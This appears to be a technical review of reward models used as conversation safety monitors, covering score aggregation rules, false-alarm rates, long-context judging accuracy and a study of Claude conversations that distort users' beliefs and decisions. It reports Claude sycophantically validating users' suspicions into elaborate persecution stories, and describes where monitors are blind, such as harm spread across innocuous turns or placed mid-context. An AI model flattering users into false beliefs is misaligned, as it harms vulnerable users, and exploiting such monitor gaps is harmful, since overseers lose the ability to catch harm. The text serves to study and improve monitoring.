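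Judging a conversation by its last score misses harm in earlier replies. A user might get dangerous instructions at turn 3, then spend the rest of the conversation planning a holiday. This matters only if the operator checks conversations after they end. A live monitor that checks the latest score after every turn will flag the conversation as soon as any reply falls below the threshold, just as a rule based on the minimum score would.

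None of these rules accounts for persistence. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every turn has the same risk score, the weighted mean equals that score however many turns there are, so twenty mildly suspicious turns score no worse than one. The minimum and the last score have the same limitation. Corll's alternative starts with the highest risk score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, plus bonuses for other warning signs. Four turns with a risk of 0.5 each average 0.5, below Corll's threshold of 0.7, but they score 0.95 under the new rule.

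Corll tested the rule on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real conversations with ChatGPT. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. The risk scores came from matching phrases in the user's messages, not from a reward model. Corll built most of the attacks by combining sentences from the same categories that the detector looks for, so the detection rate is probably inflated. Detection was also sensitive to the persistence factor. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks with identical scores reached the threshold together.

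A similar rule for reward models could use a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control that Corll cites as an inspiration. At each turn, the monitor subtracts the score from an expected value, adds the difference to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. With an expected value of 0.5, the totals for the example conversation are 0, 0, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.8, so a series of mediocre replies can eventually trigger an alarm. Small errors also add up. If offsets pushed every score in a harmless conversation 0.1 below the expected value, the total would reach 5 after 50 turns.

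The hardest cases are conversations in which every reply looks acceptable. No rule for combining scores can distinguish a harmful conversation from a harmless one if both produce the same sequence of scores. Corll tested the weighted mean and the new rule on two further datasets in which the harm came from innocuously worded messages, and neither caught any of it. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hateful picture stories made from images that look innocent individually, and recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and judge their accumulated meaning before carrying out each new request.

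Unlike a phrase detector, a reward model reads the conversation so far as well as the latest reply. In principle, it could give a harmless-looking answer at turn 12 a low score because of what the user revealed at turn 4. But preference training encourages this only when one of the two replies being compared responds better to the earlier turns. If both replies continue in the same harmful direction, the annotator's choice between them provides no information about whether that direction is harmful.

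### False alarms over many turns

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors at different turns are independent. The minimum rule would then flag about 39.5% of harmless 50-turn conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), but only 4.9% of harmless five-turn conversations, so a test on short conversations would reveal little of the problem.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 39.5% of harmless 50-reply conversations. Errors in the same conversation are usually correlated, which lowers this rate. A user writing a murder mystery will probably trigger several false alarms, while a user asking about tax will trigger none. If the errors always came together, the rate would be 1% for conversations of any length, so a real monitor's rate is likely to fall between 1% and 39.5%. An operator can find the actual rate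 only by testing the monitor on whole harmless conversations of realistic length. If errors were independent, keeping the rate at 1% over 50 replies would require the monitor to flag no more than about one harmless reply in 5,000.

The problem is much worse because harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful conversations, with a 1% false positive rate per conversation, would flag 90 of those and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 39.5%, it would flag more than 39,000 harmless conversations, and about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

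As with the Llama 2 filter, precision on a test set with many harmful examples is a poor predictor of precision in use. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a precision of 93.5% for a detector trained on whole conversations. The detector caught 78.6% of unsafe conversations and flagged 5.5% of benign ones, but half of the 364 test conversations were unsafe. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were unsafe, the same rates would give a precision of about 1.4%. Corll reports a precision of 81.5% where attacks made up about 5.5% of conversations. If attacks made up 1 in 1,000, that precision would fall to about 7%.

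For half of the flags to be right in the example with 90% detection, the false positive rate per conversation would have to be about 0.09%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below this would take more than 3,300 harmless conversations without a false alarm, because zero false alarms in n conversations implies a true rate below roughly 3/n at that confidence level. If there were any false alarms, it would take considerably more conversations.

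A second, independent check can help. If a second monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate checked only the 1,089 flagged conversations, it would keep 81 of the harmful ones and about 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 89%. The improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a harmless murder mystery, and the second check would then remove few false alarms.

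The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after it flags a conversation. With 8% precision, a human reviewer would read about 12 flagged conversations to find one that was harmful, which might be worthwhile for a serious harm. Ending conversations automatically at the same threshold would cut off about 11 harmless conversations for every harmful one. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* likewise advises operators to set the threshold according to how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. Operators could use one threshold for human review and a much stricter one for automatic action.

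### Tests of the rules

Researchers have had to choose an aggregation rule in several recent studies, but none of these studies was designed to find the best rule for a reward model used as a safety monitor. In *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) give each dialogue the score of its lowest-scoring turn. Their benchmark contains 4,053 adversarial dialogues of three to ten turns in Chinese and English. LLM judges score each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 for recognising unsafe content, handling it and holding a consistent position, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack. The researchers argue that taking the minimum matches human intuition, since one compromised reply can undermine a whole conversation.

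Five experts assessed 100 of the dialogues to check the scores, and they agreed with the LLM judges more than 80% of the time. This supports the judges' scoring but is little evidence for the minimum rule, because Cao and colleagues didn't compare it with the mean or the last score. The verdicts are also sensitive to the threshold. The chatbots' average scores for different types of harm ranged from about 6.6 to 8.3, so a judge that was half a point stricter could change the verdict on many dialogues from safe to successful attack.

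Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, did compare rules, but as a way of training a chatbot that handles both text and images. The chatbot generated eight versions of each dialogue, and another model scored every reply for helpfulness and safety. The researchers' own rule gave more weight to turns where safety varied a lot among the eight versions and was low on average. They calculated a value for each turn,

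U = (variance of the safety scores) × e^(−mean safety score),

and converted these values into weights that add up to 1. The reward for a dialogue was the weighted sum of its turn scores. They compared this with equal weights and with a rule based on the minimum safety score, testing the trained chatbots on adversarial dialogues of eight turns.

| Rule used in training | Unsafe replies | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
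|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 29.5% | 27.4% | 53.5% |
| Minimum safety score | 10.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Variance-based weights | 28.1% | 63.2% | 58.2% |

The win rates come from GPT-4o's comparisons with the original chatbot, so 50% means no change. The original chatbot gave unsafe replies 48.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prefer their own rule because it gives the best balance of helpfulness and safety. For a monitor, the result for the minimum is more interesting, because training on the worst turn led to about a third as many unsafe replies as either alternative. Yet the minimum had the lowest safety win rate, so even within one experiment, the best rule depends on how safety is measured.

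The variance-based weights would be awkward to use in a monitor. A deployed conversation has only one reply per turn, so the operator would have to generate several more to calculate the variance. The weights can also be too low for unsafe turns. Zhu and colleagues maintain that the formula still penalises turns where the chatbot is consistently unsafe, but if all eight replies are equally unsafe, the variance is zero, and so is U. Such a turn gets the lowest possible weight, the same as one where all eight replies are perfectly safe. The experiment measures how each rule shapes a chatbot during training, and a rule that works well there could still raise too many false alarms in a monitor.

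Testing any rule for combining scores requires someone to judge which turns or conversations are harmful. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found in *DistressBench* that this can be hard even for experts. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts, self-harm or related distress. Of these, 419 have more than one turn, almost always three. Each conversation has a list of specific criteria for a good response, such as giving the number of a crisis line.

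Three clinicians judged whether the final replies in a sample of 75 conversations met the criteria, with reasonable agreement (kappa = 0.64). They also rated 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, with the earlier conversation as context, but their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.03). Rein and colleagues withdrew these ratings and made no claims about how safety changed from turn to turn.

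The contrast doesn't prove that turns are harder to judge than endings. The final-turn task asked precise yes-or-no questions, while the turn-by-turn task asked for a general impression of safety, and vague questions tend to produce disagreement. Kappa can also be low when raters agree most of the time, if nearly all the replies fall into one category. Suppose two raters each call 95% of replies safe. With a kappa of 0.03, they would agree on about 91% of replies. But a monitor has to find the unsafe replies, and when one rater called a reply unsafe, the other would agree only about 8% of the time.

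Rein and colleagues also compared two scoring rules, using a panel of three LLM judges on 41 multi-turn conversations. One rule scored only the final reply. The other gave the chatbot credit if any reply met a criterion, except that criteria about avoiding harm required every reply to be harmless, which works like a minimum rule. The final-reply rule agreed much better with the clinicians, with a kappa of 0.81 against 0.61 and matching verdicts on 91.2% of criteria against 83.2%. On the criteria about avoiding harm, kappa was 0.55 for the final-reply rule and 0.29 when every reply had to be harmless.

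This result is weaker evidence for using the last score over the minimum than it looks, because the clinicians were told to grade the final reply. As the researchers point out, a rule that also used the final reply was bound to match the clinicians better. They chose the final-turn rule, arguing that a user experiences the reply they actually receive. But a user in crisis also receives the earlier replies, and may act on bad advice from the first one before the chatbot improves. A fair comparison would need clinicians to judge whole conversations without being told which turn to grade.

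The benchmark's companion set comes closer to this. It has 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 turns each, all with the same chatbot, and the labels apply to the whole conversation. Eighteen contain at least one violation, and 15 contain the most common one, sycophantic engagement with a user in crisis. An operator could use the set to see how many of the 18 each aggregation rule catches. But only two conversations have no violations, which is too few to estimate the false positive rate usefully.

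## Do reward models judge less accurately as the conversation grows longer?

Some reward models judge much less accurately when they have thousands of tokens to read, though part of the drop comes from models that give no usable answer. Most of the evidence is from long documents, and much less is from long dialogue. Bai and colleagues' preference models were nearly as accurate on later turns as on the first, but the conversations were short.

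A reward model scoring the last reply in a 50-turn conversation has to read 15,000 tokens if each turn has 300. Every rule for combining scores uses that score without checking its accuracy. If errors become more common as conversations grow longer, they will be concentrated in the late turns, where harm that builds up slowly tends to appear.

### Accuracy on long documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that read long inputs. Each item has a question, a long context such as a report or code, and two to four replies. The researchers took questions with known answers from existing datasets, had various language models write replies, and ranked the replies with automatic measures such as overlap with a reference summary. To make some replies worse, they cut part of the context or added irrelevant text to it before the language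 model answered. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of replies and 900 tasks with three or four replies to rank, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave pairs of replies to four generative reward models, two of them general language models and two fine-tuned judges. The test covered two tasks, answering questions about a single document and solving synthetic reasoning problems. For each task, they sampled 150 items from each of seven length intervals between 0 and 128K tokens.

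Most of the models did well when the context was under 1K tokens. The best, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was right on nearly 100% of the document questions. At 4K tokens, all four fell below 50%, and none consistently rose above it at greater lengths. Larger models had little advantage on long inputs, where Qwen3-8B did about as well as models with 70 billion parameters.

The sudden drop at 4K doesn't appear in the main test, which covered more tasks. Three of the four models were in both tests, and all three scored above 50% at 4K in the main one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model picked the better reply, rounded to whole numbers.

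| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 48 | 35 | 23 | 45 | 25 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 41 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B got much worse with length, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best at 128K. These two more likely did better because the items were different than because they had more to read. Across the whole benchmark, question answering makes up about 46% of the items at 128K but only 12% at 4K, where summaries and safety items are more common. Because the mix of tasks changes with length, the table can't isolate the effect of length.

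### Wrong answers and missing answers

Some of the results are too low to be near-random, which is how Tang and colleagues describe accuracy below 50%. A model guessing on 150 two-way choices would score between about 42% and 58% in 95 tests out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128K, and OffsetBias scored 0% in the main test from 16K onwards. A judge that always picked the first reply would also score about 50%, as long as the better reply came first half the time.

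A score far below 50% means the model either systematically prefers the worse reply or often fails to return a valid verdict. Tang and colleagues found signs of both. With long inputs, models often ignored the required answer format or judged without using the context, and some wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. When the researchers used two standard methods to extend one model's reading limit to 128K tokens, it developed a strong length-related bias. OffsetBias derives from a language model with a limit of about 8K tokens, so the longer items probably didn't fit, which alone may explain its score.

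These failures can all produce the same accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the better reply in 25% of pairs. It might return no verdict on half of them and guess at random on the rest. It might return no verdict on two-thirds and judge the rest fairly well, getting three-quarters of them right. Or it might answer every time and be wrong in three-quarters of pairs.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports invalid answers separately. It tests how well reward models judge long replies, most of them over 1,000 tokens. In four of its five subsets, the model picks the best of four replies, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table covers three fine-tuned judges on those four subsets. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the researchers counted invalid answers as wrong.

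| Judge | Correct, all items | Invalid answers | Correct, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 23.3% | about 67% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 7.9% | about 62% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1% | 68.8% | about 80% |

Skywork-Critic's overall accuracy looks like guessing, but it was right about 80% of the time when it gave a valid answer. That figure probably overstates its ability, because it may have answered mostly easy items. Huang and colleagues attribute the invalid answers to overfitting. These judges had learned to compare two replies and couldn't reliably follow instructions for other tasks.

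Unlike a wrong verdict, a missing verdict is visible, so the monitor can try again or send the conversation to a person. This works only if the software doesn't treat a missing verdict as a safe one.

Scalar reward models always output a number, so they can't fail to answer in this way. But if a conversation is too long for the model and the software cuts off the beginning, the model will still return an ordinary-looking score for the rest, so the failure can go unnoticed.

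### Safety judgements on long inputs

Long-RewardBench has 140 safety items, each with a pair of replies. Tang and colleagues took the prompts from LongSafety, a benchmark that tests safety on long inputs, and from other safety collections. They generated the replies so that safety and quality would sometimes conflict.

Without extra training, Qwen2.5-72B picked the better reply in 73.8% of these pairs and Llama-3.3-70B in 66.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 37.9%, although it scored 89.6% on the safety section of the original RewardBench. With 140 items, guessing would usually give between 42% and 58%, so chance probably doesn't explain Gemini's result. It may have given invalid answers, or it may have preferred more useful replies to safer ones. The published scores don't show which.

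These results also come from much shorter inputs than the benchmark's 128K limit suggests. Of the 140 safety items, 107 are in the 4K group, 12 in the 8K group and 21 in the 16K group. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about safety judgements at 32K tokens or above, and very little above 4K.

Tang and colleagues also developed a two-stage method for training reward models to read long inputs. The first stage teaches a model to give valid answers and use the relevant parts of the context. Because even strong models make mistakes on very long texts, the researchers give a strong model only the passages that matter for a judgement, and it writes a verdict with an explanation. They then put irrelevant passages back around the important ones until the text reaches the desired length, and train the reward model to produce the same verdict from the full text. For safety examples, they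 start with a short labelled exchange, turn it into a brief story and hide the story in a longer neutral passage.

The second stage trains the model to write explanations that match its verdicts. Several strong models score each reply separately and explain their scores. The researchers use majority voting to choose a consistent judgement as the good example and inconsistent ones as bad examples. They then minimise

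−log σ(β·a₊ − β·a₋ − γ),

where a₊ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the consistent judgement, and a₋ is the same average for the inconsistent ones. The constant β sets the scale, and γ sets the margin by which the consistent judgement should win. This is close to the Bradley–Terry penalty, but it compares judgements instead of replies.

The next table gives accuracy on the safety pairs before training and after each stage.

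| Generative model | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.0% | 44.4% | 60.0% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 32.5% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 47.9% | 57.1% |

All four models ended between 57% and 61%, and those that started lowest gained most. This suggests that much of the training taught models to give valid answers, and that it did less to improve their judgement of safety. Con-J's accuracy across all tasks also fits this explanation, since at 128K tokens it rose from 0.8% to 63.5% after the first stage alone.

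Two scalar models are a useful comparison because they don't have to follow an answer format. Before long-input training, GRM-Llama3-8B was right on 64.3% of the safety pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 59.3%, about as accurate as the generative models became after training. When Tang and colleagues adapted their method to these two models, average accuracy over the whole benchmark rose by two or three points, but safety accuracy fell to 56.4% and 52.1%. The paper still claims consistent improvement across all tasks. The declines could be partly chance because there were so few safety items, but operators shouldn't assume that training a reward model on long inputs will make it a better judge of safety.

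### Documents and dialogue

A long conversation gives a reward model a different task than a long document does. Most of the long contexts in Long-RewardBench are documents, and the model has to find the few passages that determine the correct answer and check the replies against them.

Some safety problems in dialogue similarly depend on one earlier message. Suppose a user mentions at turn 4 that they have diabetes and asks at turn 30 for a plan to fast for three days. The diabetes makes an ordinary fasting plan dangerous, and a model that can find a fact in a long report has a better chance of connecting the two messages.

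Other harms can't be found in any single passage. For example, a user and a chatbot may become slightly more certain of a false belief at each turn, so that the harm develops gradually over many messages. Because the chatbot wrote about half of the context, a reward model that checks whether the latest reply fits that context may find that it fits perfectly. Training a model to be faithful to a document could make this worse, because agreement with the earlier text would count in the reply's favour.

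Dialogue can also be easier to judge than a document of the same length, because the last few messages often contain most of what a reader needs to assess the reply. A reward model that ignored the first 10,000 tokens of a conversation might still have high average accuracy, even if it misjudged the replies that depended on an early message.

### Where the error appears

How well a reward model detects harm may also depend on where in the text the harm occurs. To test this, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write replies of eight lengths, from 1K to 8K tokens, to each of 100 instructions. They then made pairs of almost identical replies, one containing a harmful phrase or a false statement and the other containing a similar but harmless or correct passage in the same place. The reward model had to prefer the clean version.

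The researchers made one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, spread through the text, and produced 7,200 pairs across both kinds of error. Making a separate pair for each insertion would give exactly that number (2 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8)), so each pair probably differed in only one place.

Researchers tested one generative judge, GPT-4o, and one scalar model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on replies of 1K to 2K tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as replies grew longer. It also detected errors near the beginning or end of a reply more reliably than errors in the middle, a pattern that other researchers have found when language models read long texts. The scalar model's accuracy changed much less with length, but it detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones.

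Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model learned this bias from its training data. The two texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only in the reply, so the useful information is always towards the end. If they are right, the same bias could affect scalar models when they read conversations.

That would favour scoring each reply as it arrives over giving the model a finished transcript. The reply being scored would then always be at the end of the input, whereas most replies in a finished 50-turn transcript are far from the end. But the model would still be less sensitive to what the user revealed earlier, so it might miss the danger in the fasting plan.

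This is the best-controlled evidence on length among these studies, because the two replies in each pair match closely and the kinds of error stay the same at every length. But it covers only two models and comes from long single replies rather than dialogue. The planted phrases were also openly harmful or false, so they may be easier to detect than a reply whose harm depends on what came before it.

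To test whether reward models need long training examples, the same researchers made 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained scalar and generative models on each. The scalar models performed about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. Developers might therefore be able to train scalar models for long inputs on short examples, although the benchmark covers general quality and has no separate safety subset.

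Generative judges were also much less accurate when they scored each reply separately than when they saw all the candidates together. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, and GPT-4o's fell from 60.9% to 41.1%. This was mainly because the judges often gave several replies the same score, which the researchers counted as an error. A tie isn't necessarily an error for a monitor, since two safe replies can both deserve full marks. But a monitor has to score each reply on its own, and scores with many ties give the operator few useful thresholds.

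### Reliability over two turns

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, tested reward models on actual multi-turn exchanges, though these had only two turns. They proposed a measure called RETA, which asks how good the replies are that a reward model ranks highest. For each prompt, a chatbot writes many replies and a trusted judge, in this case GPT-4, rates their quality. The reward model then ranks the same replies, and the researchers keep a top fraction η, such as the top quarter. For one prompt,

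RETA(η) = (average quality of the top fraction η) / (average quality of all replies).

The final figure is the average over all prompts. If the replies average 6 out of 10 and the quarter that the reward model ranks highest averages 6.6, the value is 1.1. A reward model that ranked replies at random would score 1, and one that tended to rank bad replies highest would score below 1.

Chen and colleagues built their multi-turn benchmark from 20 varied sets of prompts in MT-bench, a collection of two-part tasks that includes reasoning and mathematics. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced 256 two-turn responses to each set. GPT-4 rated them for correctness and helpfulness, giving somewhat more weight to the second turn, and the researchers averaged ten ratings for each response.

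The researchers tested ten reward models. Nine had up to about 7 billion parameters, and the tenth was an ensemble of three models of that size. Starling-7B was the most reliable and Ziya-7B came second. Several of the other eight did no better than random selection, and some did worse. Ziya-7B had ranked only eighth on the researchers' separate helpfulness benchmark, which suggests that a good result on one set of conversations may not carry over to another.

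Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of ensemble on the two-turn tasks, and neither helped. One averaged the scores of three reward models, and the other averaged the outputs of five scoring layers in a single model. On the helpfulness benchmark, the three-model ensemble had performed close to the best of its members. All three models were trained on the same helpfulness data with slightly different settings, so they probably shared many of the mistakes that averaging might otherwise have removed.

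The poor results don't show that a second turn makes replies harder to judge. All ten models scored above 1 on the helpfulness benchmark, which also used prompts from dialogues, some with several rounds of conversation. The two benchmarks differ in subject and in how GPT-4 rated the replies. Much of the difference in scores could come from reasoning and mathematics, which small reward models trained on everyday requests may judge poorly.

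RETA is also less suitable for evaluating a monitor than for evaluating best-of-N sampling, because it measures the quality of the highest-scoring replies, while an alarm depends on the lowest-scoring ones. A reward model that cannot tell a good reply from an excellent one could have a RETA close to 1 and still give harmful replies much lower scores than harmless ones. Testing a monitor would require a similar measure for the lowest-scoring replies, with ratings of harm instead of helpfulness.

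### Finding one bad turn

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can find a single flawed reply in a conversation. It uses pairs of generated conversations about the same source document. The chatbot behaves well throughout one conversation and makes one mistake in the other. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake. This prevents it from getting credit for choosing the right conversation by luck or for the wrong reason.

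Several of the seven types of mistake depend on more than one turn, such as when the chatbot quietly contradicts an earlier reply or fails to follow an instruction that the user gave at the start. The others include inventing an answer that the document doesn't support and refusing to answer when the document has the information. The researchers generated 1,200 pairs and kept 652 after automated checks, a small human review and the removal of the hardest 5%, which were the most likely to have wrong labels.

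Twenty-one general language models were ranked as judges with Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of judging the same pair correctly. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 1959 and the worst, gpt-oss-20b, 762. By these ratings, Gemini's odds were nearly 1,000 times as high. An operator's choice of judge therefore matters even when all the candidates can read the whole conversation.

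Accuracy also depended on the type of mistake. Judges did best on invented answers and unnecessary refusals, and worst when the chatbot answered an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant or gave correct information in a confusing order. Weaker judges tended to label many different mistakes as evasion. Among the weakest, the share of answers naming evasion was up to 41.6 percentage points too high. A monitor with this fault might detect a problem but send the conversation to the wrong team or give reviewers a misleading reason.

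The ratings also show a bias towards a judge's own writing. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated but seventh on those Claude Opus 4.7 generated, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other judges kept almost the same order.

A smaller test on 100 pairs is closer to monitoring because each judge rated one conversation at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the average difference was less than 1 point. The judges' ranking was similar to their ranking when comparing pairs (a rank correlation of 0.81). As with Llama 2's average safety ratings, a large gap between averages is encouraging, but it isn't enough to calculate true and false positive rates.

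*RankJudge* provides better evidence about dialogue than Long-RewardBench does, but it tests general language models instead of trained reward models, and the mistakes it covers are mostly problems of quality. The strongest judges can evidently locate one bad turn in a conversation. However, the main results compare judges and types of mistake, not short and long conversations, so they don't show how accuracy changes between turn 5 and turn 50.

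### Changing the length and keeping the content

None of these studies varies the length of a dialogue while keeping the replies and the harm the same, so a lower score on longer conversations is hard to interpret. For example, Rein and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with users in distress. The chatbots averaged 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn tasks, but the researchers couldn't determine why. The longer tasks may have been harder, their scoring criteria may have been more demanding, or the chatbots may have done worse because they had to continue from their own earlier replies.

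*TurnWise* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison by matching a chatbot's reply in a multi-turn conversation against the same chatbot's reply to an equivalent single-turn prompt. If the multi-turn reply wins less than half the time, the conversation has probably made the chatbot's answers worse. The benchmark tests chatbots, but researchers could use the same idea to test reward models.

For example, to measure distraction, researchers could take a harmful and a harmless reply to the same message and place 0, 10, 30 or 50 turns of unrelated conversation before it. The correct choice would stay the same, so any fall in accuracy would come from the added conversation. To measure memory, they could make the harm depend on something the user revealed earlier and vary only how many turns ago the user revealed it.

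Such a test should record the reward model's scores as well as its choices. If longer conversations lowered the scores of all candidate replies by the same amount, harmless replies could fall below a monitor's threshold while the model's choices stayed the same.

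## Do preference scores penalise replies that distort a user's beliefs or decisions?

On average, preference scores don't seem to penalise such replies, according to the one study that has tested this directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among replies, which made little difference to how often the chosen replies encouraged distorted beliefs or decisions. They also estimated how common these harms are in real conversations and how users rate the conversations that contain them.

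### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did after the chat, the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects.

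Reality distortion potential is the risk that a chatbot will leave a user with false beliefs. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user who hears clicking from a smart TV and suspects a neighbour of spying. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgements to the chatbot. A user might keep asking who is in the wrong in their relationship, and the chatbot might call their partner "toxic" without asking what the user wants from it. Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that should express their own values, such as by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

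The researchers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot's failure to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. A driver who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars may still see the world accurately and act on their values.

### How common the distortions are

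The study covered 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers analysed the conversations with automated tools instead of reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as ordinary coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations (about 7%), which Claude Opus 4.5 then rated. Anthropic published a summary of the study with these approximate rates:

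| Distortion potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

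To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations for the three kinds of distortion potential and four risk factors, 350 labels in all. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated everything "mild" would do so on every conversation that wasn't severe.

Fifty conversations are also too few to measure a low false positive rate. The table implies about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 0.5% of the conversations it read, about half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. On the other hand, when the researchers tested the Haiku filter on a separate sample, it removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates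 as precise.

The differences between topics are easier to trust because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and less than 1% for software development. An operator could therefore monitor some topics much more closely than others. If 8% of conversations in a topic are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of them and flags 1% of the rest, about 89% of the conversations it flags will be harmful. But many of those would have only moderate distortion potential, which may not justify intervening.

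### Escalating and stable conversations

Reality distortion potential mostly grew as a conversation went on. In one group of severe cases, users began with a suspicion and built it into an elaborate story of surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude treated ordinary technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude agreed with what users already believed. Claude rarely invented false information.

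Value judgement and action distortion potential mostly stayed at the same level throughout a conversation. Users asked one question after another about the same relationship, or asked what to say at each step, and Claude kept answering. However, a substantial minority of the action cases escalated. Opus identified all these patterns from short summaries of groups of similar conversations, and the researchers noticed during development that such summaries weren't always faithful to the originals.

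If the patterns are right, a monitor will need more than one way to combine scores. A rule that flags falling scores could detect a delusion that grows with each reply, but it would miss a user who hands over every decision in the same way for 100 turns. A cumulative sum could detect both. But neither rule will work unless the reward model gives the individual replies low scores.

Distortion potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The same reply could therefore be riskier for one user than for another, but a reward model can account for this only if the user has revealed their circumstances in the conversation.

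### How users rate these conversations

Preference models learn from people's choices, so it matters whether people dislike distortion when they encounter it. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive, and the share was higher for interactions with moderate or severe distortion potential of any of the three kinds.

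The results were more mixed when there were signs that distortion had actually occurred. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more positive ratings than average, perhaps because they hadn't realised that the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret. The result for value judgements is less certain because the researchers had no confirmed cases to check that category's classifier against.

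These ratings don't prove that distortion made users happier. Users choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Timing may also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and distortion potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with distortion potential were therefore more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall, but the researchers compared them with a single average for the whole period. This could account for a gap of up to about three or four percentage points.

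The researchers also found that topics such as mental health tended to be more popular in months when distortion potential in those conversations was higher (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The positive correlation is weak evidence that users like distortion, since popularity and distortion potential could have risen for unrelated reasons.

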